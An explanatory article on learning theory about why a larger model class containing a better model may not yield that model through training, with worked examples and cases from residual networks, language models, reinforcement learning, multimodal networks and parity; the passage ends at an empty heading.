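# Existence and attainability in learning theory: why a better model in a larger class may not be the one training finds

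## What is the difference between a model that exists and a model that training finds?

In machine learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. A neural network is a model built from many simple units arranged in layers. Training sets the weights from data. Learning theory is the mathematical study of this process, and it has two kinds of result that readers often confuse. An existence result is a proof or explicit construction showing that some setting of the weights achieves a given performance. An attainability result is about whether a particular training method, from a given starting point and within a given budget, reaches that performance. The difference matters most when someone enlarges a model. The larger design always contains a model at least as good as the best one in the smaller design it includes, but training can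 still return a worse one.

### Classes, losses and gradient descent

The hypothesis class of a model design is the set of functions it can compute across all possible values of its weights. For example, the formula $f(x)=ax$ has a single weight $a$, and its class is the set of non-vertical straight lines through the origin. Two classes are nested when the larger contains every function in the smaller.

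A loss is a number that measures how badly a function performs. Mean squared error, the loss used below, is the average squared difference between the model's output and the right answer. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the population loss is the expected loss over new examples from the same source. Users of a model care about the population loss, but training can only use the training loss because the new examples aren't available yet.

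Most modern training is some form of gradient descent. It begins from an initialisation, usually small random weights. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The stochastic form, SGD, estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples. Either way the update depends only on the slopes at the current weights. If all the slopes are zero, the weights stop moving, however good the models elsewhere in the class may be.

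Now let class $F_1$ lie inside class $F_2$. Then

$$\min_{f\in F_2} L(f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in F_1} L(f).$$

The best function in $F_1$ is also in $F_2$, so the best function in $F_2$ is at least as good. This holds for any loss, whether measured on the training data or over the population.

A larger model class can have a strictly lower minimum loss, and sometimes theorists can calculate the drop exactly. *Observable-Level Expressivity in Fixed-Readout Quantum Neural Networks* (Bashir, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for models that apply adjustable operations to a quantum state and then make a fixed measurement. It compares three nested classes of operation on a target that involves energy leaking away at strength $\gamma$. From the smallest class to the largest, the lowest possible losses are $4\gamma^2/3$, $\gamma^2$ and $0$. No circuit depth, number of weights or training schedule can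 get a model below the minimum for its class, so the first two values limit what training can achieve. The zero only means that the third class contains a perfect model, which training may not find.

Let $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ be the functions that training returns from the two classes. The inequality implies that $L(\hat f_1)$ is at or above the first class's floor and $L(\hat f_2)$ is at or above the second's, which is no higher. It doesn't determine how far above its floor each trained model ends up. If the floors are 1 and 0, the trained losses could be 1 and 0, but they could also be 1 and 2.

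### Two data points and three weights

A case with losses of 1 and 2 is small enough to work by hand. The data are two examples, with $y=2$ at $x=1$ and $y=0$ at $x=-1$.

The small class is $f=ax$. Its training loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[(a-2)^2+a^2\right]=(a-1)^2+1.$$

Gradient descent starts at $a=0$, where the loss is 2. The slope there is $2(a-1)=-2$, so gradient descent increases $a$. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to $a=1$ shrinks by a fifth at every step, and the loss settles at 1, the lowest loss any line through the origin can reach.

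The large class is $f=u(vx+wx^2)$, with three weights. It contains the small one (set $u=1$, $w=0$, $v=a$). It also contains a perfect model: $u=v=w=1$ gives $x+x^2$, which equals 2 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=-1$. For general weights the loss simplifies to

$$(uv-1)^2+(uw-1)^2,$$

and the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=2(uv-1)v+2(uw-1)w,\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=2(uv-1)u,\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=2(uw-1)u.$$

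Every term in the three slopes has $u$, $v$ or $w$ as a factor, so all three slopes are zero at $u=v=w=0$ and gradient descent never moves. The loss stays at 2 for any step size, however long training runs. From zero weights, training reaches a loss of 1 in the small class but stays at 2 in the large class, even though the large class contains a model with loss 0.

The all-zero point is a saddle point, where the slopes are zero but the loss still decreases in some direction, so a small push is enough to leave it. Suppose training instead starts at $u=v=w=0.1$ with the same step size of 0.1. The large class improves slowly at first. After five steps its loss has fallen from 1.96 to about 1.57, while the small class's loss is already near 1.11. After seven steps the small class is still slightly ahead, at 1.04 against 1.06. The large class passes it at the eighth step, with a loss of 0.73,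 and by the thirteenth its loss is below 0.005. Starting ten times closer to zero takes roughly nine more steps. The other points with zero slopes and a loss of 2 lie on a line ($u=0$, $v=-w$), and training with small steps from a random start ends there with probability zero.

So whether the larger class wins depends on where training starts and when it stops, among other things. The weights $u=1$, $v=w=0$ compute the same function as all zeros, $f=0$, but the slopes for $v$ and $w$ there are both $-2$, and training succeeds. Rewriting the formula as $f=px+qx^2$ leaves the hypothesis class unchanged, but the loss becomes $(p-1)^2+(q-1)^2$, a plain bowl, and gradient descent now reaches zero loss from zero weights. Even $f=ax$ fails with a bad step size. At $\eta=1$ the weight alternates between 0 and 2 forever, and the loss stays at 2. Attainability is a property of the whole procedure,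 meaning the layout of the formula, the start, the step size, the number of steps and the data, so the class alone doesn't determine it.

The successful run ends near $u=1.19$, $v=w=0.84$, some distance from the weights $1,1,1$ used to prove that a perfect model exists, but it computes the same function. Training can therefore find a model that performs as well as a particular construction without finding the same weights.

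### Three kinds of error

The example has only training loss in it so far. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave the accounting that also covers new data. It involves four functions:

- $f^*$, the best possible predictor, whatever class it belongs to
- $f^*_F$, the member of the class $F$ with the lowest population loss
- $f_n$, the member of $F$ with the lowest training loss on the $n$ examples
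- $\tilde f_n$, the function that training actually returns

Writing $E$ for population loss, the excess loss of the trained model splits as

$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the class, estimation error from having finite data, and optimisation error from not finding the best fit. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random draws of the training set. The equation holds for any model and any training method because its middle terms cancel.

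Suppose the true rule is $y=1+x$, which fits both data points, and new inputs are $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ with equal probability. The best possible loss is then zero. The best model in the small class is $f=x$, which is off by exactly 1 at every input and so has a population loss of 1. The best model in the large class is about $x+0.12x^2$, with a population loss of 0.39.

| Trained model | Training loss | Population loss | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation |
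|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small class: $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large class, zero start: $0$ | 2 | 6 | 0.39 | 31.61 | −26 |
| Large class, small random start: $x+x^2$ | 0 | 32 | 0.39 | 31.61 | 0 |

The large class loses to the small one in both rows, and for different reasons. From zero weights the optimiser is stuck. From a random start it does its job perfectly, and the perfect fit to two points is wildly wrong at $x=\pm3$. The optimisation term in the middle row is negative, which looks odd but is legitimate: $f_n$ is the best fit to the training data, and a procedure that falls short of it can land on a function that does better on new inputs. (The small model's win depends on the new inputs straying beyond the old ones. If they were only ever 1 and −1, then $x+x^2$ would be perfect.)

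Enlarging the class never raises approximation error, by the nested-class inequality, but it typically raises estimation error, because a larger class holds more functions that fit the sample by accident. According to *Estimation versus approximation error*, a teaching page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, in many cases an algorithm whose class contains the optimal model ends up with a worse model than it would have found in a smaller class that excludes it. Optimisation error can move in either direction. Bottou and Bousquet's table of the effects of enlarging the class shows approximation error falling and estimation error and computing time rising, but leaves the effect on optimisation error open.

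The optimisation term enters their argument through computing time. They let the trainer stop at any point within a tolerance $\rho$ of the lowest training loss. When data are scarce and time is plentiful, the trainer can make $\rho$ tiny and the term vanishes. When time runs out first, a looser $\rho$ may lead to a lower population loss, because the trainer can then process more examples. This led them to a result that surprised many people. When data are abundant, SGD reaches a given population loss faster than careful methods, although it is a poor optimiser by the usual measure.

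Bottou and Bousquet's analysis assumes that the weights enter the formula linearly and that the loss is convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Gradient descent with a sensible step size then always approaches the minimum, so running it longer reduces the optimisation error. The version $px+qx^2$ satisfies this assumption. The version $u(vx+wx^2)$ violates it because it multiplies weights together, as every multi-layer network does, and if its weights start at zero, running gradient descent longer doesn't help. The three-way split of the error therefore still applies to neural networks, but the convergence rates do not.

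Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), divides its classical part along similar lines: which functions a network can represent efficiently, when training reaches useful solutions, and why large models do well beyond their training sample. Zhao stresses that each body of theory has its own assumptions, which is a good reason not to treat a result about representation as if it settled a question about training.

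### Universal approximation

The best-known existence results in the subject date from 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output. Such a network computes a sum

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(y_j\cdot x+\theta_j),$$

where each term is one unit and $\sigma$ is a continuous function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function $f$ on the unit cube, and any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some sum of this form stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point of the cube.

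In one dimension, the approximation can be built from units with very large weights, each of which is almost a step. One step up and another step down a little further along make a bump, and a row of bumps with the right heights can follow any curve, much as a bar chart does. A closer fit needs more bumps and steeper steps. Cybenko's proof instead works by contradiction, so it establishes that suitable weights exist without constructing them. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function, some non-zero measure would give zero when integrated against every possible unit, and the proof shows that no such measure exists.

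Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Networks with $N$ units form nested classes as $N$ grows, since setting an extra $\alpha_j$ to zero recovers the smaller network. The theorem shows that the lowest achievable approximation error in these classes falls to zero as $N$ increases without limit, but it doesn't bound the error for a network of any particular size. Cybenko wrote that "we have focused only on existence" and guessed at the end of the paper that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

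The theorem also leaves out the other two errors. It assumes the target function is known at every point of the cube, whereas a learner has a finite list of examples, and it gives no method for finding the weights. The bump picture suggests that finding them may be difficult, because a nearly vertical step is flat almost everywhere, and an example on the flat part gives gradient descent almost no slope to follow.

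Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a broader version. Their units may use any function that rises from 0 to 1, even one with jumps, and their targets include practically every function that arises in applications. They concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that is partly random. In the later accounting, too few units means approximation error, inadequate learning covers the estimation and optimisation terms, and randomness in the target raises the loss of even the best predictor, $f^*$. They left open how many units a given accuracy requires.

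Zero approximation error is easy to achieve. Sutherland (2025) points out in *Universal Approximation*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, that the set of all functions has it. But that set is useless for learning, because a finite sample doesn't rule out any behaviour at points outside it.

### Recent constructions, and two cases where training gets there

Researchers still publish many proofs that a model exists, often with exact sizes and explicit weights, and careful researchers note that training may not find it. In *Differentiable Horn Programs*, Mejri (2026) designed a smooth, trainable operator that carries out chains of if-then rules. The paper gives a formula for weights that make the operator derive exactly the right conclusions for any rule set of a certain type. With those weights, it made no errors on 2,000 test cases, using rule sets with up to 504 propositions.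 But Mejri wrote that "Expressivity is a necessary but not sufficient condition for learnability", and reported that gradient descent on synthetic rule sets ends far from the constructed weights, though accuracy on unfamiliar cases can still be substantial. The sharp slopes that make the construction exact may also slow learning, so Mejri proposes starting training with gentle slopes and sharpening them gradually, but has not shown that this works.

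Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, gives network sizes sufficient to produce outputs with any prescribed number of holes of each dimension. The paper proves that such a network exists, "not that it is consistently reachable through algorithms such as gradient descent". Beshkov adds, following earlier work by Hanin and Rolnick, that a network can typically learn fewer functions from its initialisation than it can express. Beshkov also suggests that these sizes could serve as a lower bound for learning. That would hold if the construction were the smallest possible, but Beshkov conjectures that a hidden layer of $d+1$ units suffices for a $d$-dimensional sphere, where the proof uses up to $3d+2$. If so, a network smaller than the proven size might also learn the shape.

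For some simple networks, training almost always finds a model that can do the task when one exists. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes a family of networks for which an arithmetic condition determines whether a task can be represented at all. In 585 training runs, all 510 on tasks that the condition ruled out failed. Of the other 75, 74 succeeded, and the last succeeded with longer training.

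A theorem about attainability has to specify much more than an existence theorem. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) fix the network design and the step sizes before any dataset is chosen. They then draw the initial weights at random and require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, gradient descent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible training loss in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. They proved that some designs meet this requirement with a number of weights proportional to the number of training examples, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees of this kind for deep networks required the number of weights to be at least the eighth power of the number of examples. For 50,000 images that is about $4\times10^{37}$ weights, while the 18-layer network that Kawaguchi and Huang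 trained to perfect training accuracy has about 11 million. Their guarantee covers only training loss. The same network also reached perfect training accuracy on random noise with random labels, which contains no pattern that could carry over to new examples.

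## Can a larger network train to a worse result than a smaller one it contains?

Yes, and full-size networks have done so from ordinary random weights, even after long training, whereas the three-weight model did so only from special starting weights or when training stopped early. One of the two best-known cases came from adding layers and the other from adding a second kind of input, and they failed in different ways.

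### Deeper networks with higher training error

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained "plain" networks of different depths, in which each layer passes its output only to the next, to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. The 56-layer network ended with a higher error than the 20-layer one on the test images, and also on the 50,000 training images. The error of a 110-layer version stayed above 60%.

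A 56-layer network that matches the 20-layer one exists. Copying the trained 20 layers into the deeper network and making each of the other 36 an identity layer, whose output equals its input, gives a network that computes the same function and makes the same errors. In each layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of units in the layer below, a learned rescaling follows, and a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. An added layer computes the identity if each unit has a weight of 1 on its counterpart below and 0 on everything else, and the rescaling leaves the values as they were. The ReLU then changes nothing, because the incoming values have already passed through one and contain no negatives. So the lowest training error available to the 56-layer design is no higher than the 20-layer network's, but the trained 56-layer network had a higher training error than the 20-layer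 one.

Kaiming He and colleagues saw the same thing on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the top-1 error, the percentage of validation images for which the model's top-ranked label is wrong.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| Residual network | 27.88 | 25.03 |

The 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, so overfitting can't explain the plain networks' results. A network that overfits has a low error on its training images and a high error on new ones. In the three-way split of the error, the deeper network's problem was optimisation error.

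Training problems in deep networks are often blamed on vanishing gradients. Training computes the gradients, or slopes, for an early layer by multiplying together one factor for every later layer, and a long product of small factors is close to zero. He and colleagues doubted this explanation because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals at every layer, and because they checked the gradients and found their sizes healthy. The 34-layer plain network also worked fairly well, with an error close to the 28.07% they measured for VGG-16, a leading network from 2014.

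"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" conjectures that deep plain networks may converge at an exponentially low rate, and leaves the cause for later work. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the deeper network's higher training error. But if the rate is exponentially low, a threefold longer run would make little difference, so this test can't distinguish a stuck network from an extremely slow one. Either way, training did not reach the better model in the time allowed.

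### Residual connections

Suppose a few neighbouring layers ought to compute some function $H(x)$ of their input $x$. In a plain network the layers have to produce all of $H(x)$. He and colleagues changed the block of layers to

$$y=F(x)+x,$$

where $F$ is the function the layers compute and a shortcut connection adds the input back unchanged. The layers now only have to supply the difference, $F(x)=H(x)-x$. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, gradient descent can get there by driving the weights in $F$ to zero. Training starts from small weights around zero, and He and colleagues also used weight decay, a mild pull on every weight towards zero. In a plain block the identity needs a particular pattern of ones and zeros, and nothing in the training procedure favours that pattern.

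The change resembles rewriting $u(vx+wx^2)$ as $px+qx^2$. The shortcuts add no weights, and He and colleagues expected both forms to be able to approximate the same functions and to differ only in how easy they are to learn. The results in the table fit that view. At 18 layers the two designs were about equally accurate, although the residual one trained faster. At 34 layers the residual network's error was 3.5 points lower than the plain network's, and its training error was lower too. A 152-layer residual network reached an error of 21.43%.

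A useful block is rarely an exact identity, but He and colleagues also argued that it is usually closer to the identity than to zero, which makes $x$ a better reference point. On CIFAR-10, they found that layers in residual networks generally produced smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, and that these outputs were smaller still in deeper residual networks. Shortcuts around a single layer gave no advantage. Such a block computes $y=Wx+x$, which is close to an ordinary linear layer.

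Residual connections solved the optimisation problem in these experiments, but a different problem appeared at extreme depth. A residual network with 1,202 layers got below 0.1% training error on CIFAR-10, yet its test error was 7.93%, against 6.43% for the best run of a 110-layer network with a similar training error. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million weights for 50,000 training images. They did not test this explanation by adding stronger regularisation (extra constraints that discourage overfitting).

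### Do language models use all their layers?

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses the same shortcut. For each piece of text it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds an update to it. In the most common version, Pre-LN, each layer computes its update from a normalised copy of the stream. Extra layers usually improve these models, but many of the layers contribute little.

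In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the number of layers, picked the best learning rate (step size) for each depth, and kept everything else fixed. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with the best-fitting linear function raised the loss by more than 10%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

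| Layers | Weights | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 13.72 | 24.20 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 | 25.20 | 13 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 | 26.39 | 15 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 | 27.52 | 18 |

The deeper models were better every time, unlike He's plain networks. But twenty more layers and about 2.5 times the weights lowered perplexity by less than 2%, and only six of the twenty counted as effective. Muhtar and colleagues trace this to the growth of the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, which becomes so large that later layers hardly change it and behave almost like identities. Plain networks had trouble learning the identity, but deep transformers seem to drift towards it even when another function might work better. A 32-layer model with 1.2 billion weights and several design choices that reduce this growth was 4.6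 points more accurate than a naively trained 32-layer baseline.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the later layers' updates change. Layers in the second half of the network had little effect on one another and almost none on the predictions for later words, though they mattered a good deal for the word being predicted at that point. The paper also tried to predict the internal state of a deep Qwen model from that of a shallower one trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. Models also did not use more of their depth for harder questions.

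The later paper *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same pattern elsewhere. Larger models have more effective layers, but the ratio of effective to total layers stays stable. Models further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed no significant increase in effective depth over the Qwen models they started from. These studies describe what training produced, but they don't establish that there exists a model of the same size that uses its layers better. Csordás and colleagues also found, across 132 open models, that deeper ones generally perform better.

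Some newer designs do get more out of depth. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, held the total at about 400 million weights and made models deeper by making them narrower. The 32-layer networks in this comparison don't contain the 16-layer ones, because each layer has less room, so a worse result for the deeper model needn't mean that training missed a better one. With the standard Pre-LN design the validation loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. Two alternatives went the other way:

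- **Hyper-connections**, which keep several residual streams and learn how to mix them, improved from 2.729 to 2.699.
- **Full attention residuals**, which let each layer read a weighted mix of all earlier layers' outputs, improved from 2.751 to 2.718.

Networks with attention residuals and networks with hyper-connections both kept improving as layers were added, up to 70. The recent models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs. But the gain is sensitive to details. A block version of attention residuals that uses fewer computing resources performed best at 20 layers and was worse at 32, and one hyper-connection run with 500 million weights failed because its gradients exploded.

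### Deep reinforcement learning

Larger networks still perform worse than smaller ones in deep reinforcement learning, where a network controls an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks of increasing depth and width to play Atari games. Both the scores and the size of the gradients collapsed in the deeper networks. Vanishing gradients therefore do occur in this setting, although He and colleagues had reason to rule them out for their image networks.

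To find out why, they went back to CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks all fitted the data. They then shuffled the labels periodically during training to imitate reinforcement learning, where the targets change with the agent's behaviour. Shallow networks partly recovered after each shuffle, but deep ones did not, so the failure required both depth and changing targets.

Replacing the optimiser with one that accounts for the curvature of the loss prevented the collapse in the standard deep networks. Changing the optimiser does not change the hypothesis class, so the class must already have contained the better models. Adding connections that feed the image features directly to every later layer also prevented the collapse. With both changes, the agent beat the original in 90% of 57 games, with a median improvement of 83.27%.

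In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the harm from enlarging the network came from the layer that receives the output of the image-processing part. Enlarging only this layer, until the network had as many weights as the fully enlarged one, lowered performance nearly as much.

Under other conditions, depth helps a great deal. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, noted that most work in reinforcement learning used two to five layers and that earlier attempts to go deeper had brought limited or negative returns. They trained agents to reach goals in simulated environments, using residual connections, normalisation and a self-supervised objective. The network learned to recognise which future states belong to the same run as the current state and action, so it needed no hand-made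 reward signal. Going from 4 layers to 64 improved performance by 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks and more than 50 times on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often changed little until the network reached a critical depth. The 4-layer humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while the 16-layer one walked upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, the 64-layer humanoid collapsed on the ground, but the 256-layer one got over the wall.

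Some of that gain may arise because the layers in the shallower networks are poorly connected. *ANCRe* (2026) replaced the fixed shortcuts with learned ones, and on goal-reaching tasks of this kind its 16-layer network matched or beat a standard network four times as deep.

### Adding sound to a video network

A network can also grow by taking in another modality, or kind of input, such as sound. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, studied networks that process each modality separately, join the results near the end and pass them to a classifier. A network of this kind for video and sound contains the video-only network, because setting the classifier's weights on the sound features to zero removes the sound's effect on the output. On Kinetics, a benchmark of video clips showing 400 human actions, joint training still gave lower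 accuracy than training on the best single modality. Optical flow, listed in the table, records how things move between frames.

| Inputs | Joint training (%) | Best single input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (video) |
| Video and optical flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (video) |
| Optical flow and sound | 58.3 | 62.1 (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (video) |

This failure is different from the one He and colleagues found. The network with video and sound had a lower training error than the video-only network, as the larger class allowed, but a higher validation error. The muted solution was available, but it fitted the training data less well, so minimizing the training loss did not favor it.

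The joint network has nearly twice as many weights, which makes overfitting more likely, but standard remedies did little. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached 72.9%, and training each part separately beforehand reached 71.7%. Wang, Tran and Feiszli attributed the problem to combining the two networks, because the sound network overfits much sooner than the video network and no single training schedule suits both.

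To measure this they compared two changes over a stretch of training: how much the validation loss falls, $G$, and how much the gap between validation and training loss grows, $O$. A high ratio $O/G$ means that most of what the network is picking up won't carry over to new data. Their method, Gradient-Blending, gives the network a separate classifier for each modality as well as the joint one, and adds up the classifiers' losses with weights

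$$w_k\;\propto\;\frac{G_k}{O_k^2}.$$

Suppose the video classifier's validation loss falls by $G = 0.5$ while its gap grows by $O = 0.25$, and the sound classifier's loss falls by 0.1 while its gap grows by 0.4. The ratios $G/O^2$ are 8 and 0.625, so video gets 93% of the two classifiers' combined weight. Weighting classifiers in proportion to $G/O^2$ minimises the expected square of $O/G$ for a single small training step, provided that their overfitting is uncorrelated.

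On Kinetics the calculation gave weights of 0.630 to video, 0.014 to sound and 0.356 to the joint classifier. Training with these weights fixed reached 74.7%, and recalculating them every few epochs (passes through the data) reached 75.8%. That is 3.2 points above video alone and 4.1 above joint training, which scored 71.7% in this comparison rather than 71.4%. The sound was therefore useful, and the classes that gained most included clapping and laughing. Ordinary joint training sometimes beats the best single modality. On a set of sound events, it scored 36.5 on average precision against 29.1 for the best single modality, and Gradient-Blending raised the score to 37.8.

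### How random starting weights pick a modality

Overfitting is one explanation for the loss of accuracy. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that accuracy can also drop because gradient descent learns the features of one modality and barely learns the other's.

Their theorem concerns artificial data with $K$ classes and two modalities. Each class has its own feature, a fixed direction, in each modality. In an example from class $y$, that class's feature is normally strong, a few others are weaker, and there is some noise. With a small probability $\mu_r$, modality $r$ is "insufficient" for that example. The right feature is then so weak that the others outweigh it, and a classifier using that modality alone will get the example wrong.

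For each class $j$ the network has a handful of units per modality and adds up their outputs:

$$f_j(X)=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\left[\sigma(\langle w_{j,l,1},X^1\rangle)+\sigma(\langle w_{j,l,2},X^2\rangle)\right].$$

Here $X^1$ and $X^2$ are the two inputs, the $w$ are the weights, and $\sigma$ is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like $x^q$, with $q\ge 3$, for small positive inputs. Let $\Gamma_r$ be the best alignment between any of the class's units for modality $r$ and the feature it should detect. Early in training, with step size $\eta$, this alignment grows roughly as

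$$\Gamma_r\leftarrow\Gamma_r+\eta A_r\,\Gamma_r^{\,q-1},$$

where $A_r$ reflects how strong the feature is in the data. Because of the power $q-1$, growth speeds up sharply as the alignment increases, so a small lead becomes a huge one. Take $q=3$, equal $A_r$ and small steps, and let chance start one modality at 0.0011 and the other at 0.0010. When the first reaches 1, the second is at about 0.011. Ordinary exponential growth would have kept them within 10% of each other.

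Once the leading modality classifies most training examples correctly, the loss gives the other little gradient, so the other stays near its starting level until training has nearly converged. Which modality leads can differ from class to class. A stronger feature makes a modality more likely to lead, but Huang and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that the weaker one leads instead.

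Both kinds of network provably reach zero training error, but their test errors differ. Let $\mu_r$ be the fraction of examples in which modality $r$ alone is insufficient, and $p_r$ the probability that modality $r$ wins in joint training. A network trained on modality $r$ alone has a test error close to $\mu_r$, whereas the joint network's is close to $p_1\mu_1+p_2\mu_2$. This is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than the error of the better single modality. With $\mu_1=1\%$, $\mu_2=5\%$ and $p_1=p_2=1/2$, the joint network misclassifies about 3% of examples. A network that had learned both sets of features would be wrong only when both inputs were insufficient, which would happen about 0.05% of the time if the two were independent.

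The proof assumes a very large number of classes, one-layer encoders, a final layer with fixed weights, fusion by simple addition, and training from scratch with gradient descent. Real systems break most of these conditions, so the theorem shows that competition can happen but not how often it does. Huang and colleagues looked for it in a product classifier that used photographs and text. After joint training, they tested the image part on its own, and its accuracy dropped to zero for some classes, such as "fabric".

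### Words, images and sensors in current models

The problem persists in some recent systems. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SiMO*, studied groups of vehicles that share sensor data to detect objects. Their model trained on both laser scans and camera images did worse than one trained on laser scans alone. They suggest that the laser-scan part of the network learns first and dominates training because laser scans give three-dimensional positions so directly. They avoid this by training each part separately before joining them.

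Large-scale training on text and images gives milder results. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on 520 billion tokens (pieces) of text and about as many tokens of visual data, and compared it with a model trained on the text alone. Adding raw video slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text. Adding images with captions worsened it, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the unusual language of captions. Giving text and images separate feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, improved results for both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also found that separate feed-forward blocks reduce competition, and that simple tasks in one modality help the other modalities, while complex tasks compete with them for capacity.

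Even when adding images doesn't hurt, a model may not make much use of them. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers by models that take in images and text. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to check whether that state contained the visual evidence for the right answer. They estimated that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probes.

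A model can also rely on text at the expense of its other inputs. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested a language model that combines text with other modalities to judge video clips. The model was right in 90–98% of cases where the modalities agreed, but in only 17–59% where they conflicted. Its answer followed the text in 41–83% of the conflict cases. When the text was removed, the same model, with its weights unchanged, got 63–87% of the conflict cases right. This doesn't mean it would do better without text in general, because the text is often misleading in the conflict cases. But the other inputs did contain the evidence, and the trained model could use it when the text was absent.

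## Can gradient descent fail on a function that a small network computes exactly?

Yes, and the standard example is parity. Take $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and choose a subset $S$ of them. The parity function $p_S$ is the product of the chosen inputs:

$$p_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

A parity function equals $+1$ when an even number of its chosen inputs are $-1$, and $-1$ when an odd number are. Flipping any chosen input flips the output, and the other inputs have no effect. A small network can compute this function exactly, but when there are many chosen inputs, making an ordinary network deeper or wider doesn't help gradient descent learn it. Kaiming He and colleagues, by contrast, got their deep image networks to train by adding shortcut connections.

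### A network that computes parity

Suppose there are three inputs and all of them count. Let $s=x_1+x_2+x_3$, and write $[z]_+$ for $\max(z,0)$, the ReLU function. The network

$$f=-1+[s+3]_+-2[s+1]_++2[s-1]_+$$

has three hidden units and computes the parity exactly. The sum $s$ can take only four values, so it's easy to check them all.

| $s$ | Inputs equal to −1 | $f$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
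| −3 | 3 | −1 + 0 − 0 + 0 = −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 + 2 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 + 4 − 4 + 0 = −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 + 6 − 8 + 4 = 1 | 1 |

Each hidden unit puts a bend in the graph of $f$ against $s$, and the bends make a zigzag that goes up, down and up again. The trick works for any number of inputs because a parity depends only on the sum of the chosen ones. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a general version with $|S|+1$ hidden units, where $|S|$ is the number of chosen inputs and $s$ is their sum:

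$$N(x)=\big[\,|S|+1-s\,\big]_+ +\sum_{j=1}^{|S|}4j(-1)^j\big[\,|S|+1-2j-s\,\big]_+.$$

The weights are modest too. Their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is at most $6|S|^{3/2}$. A network with 101 hidden units and a weight norm of at most 6,000 can therefore compute a parity of 100 inputs with zero approximation error.

### What happens in training

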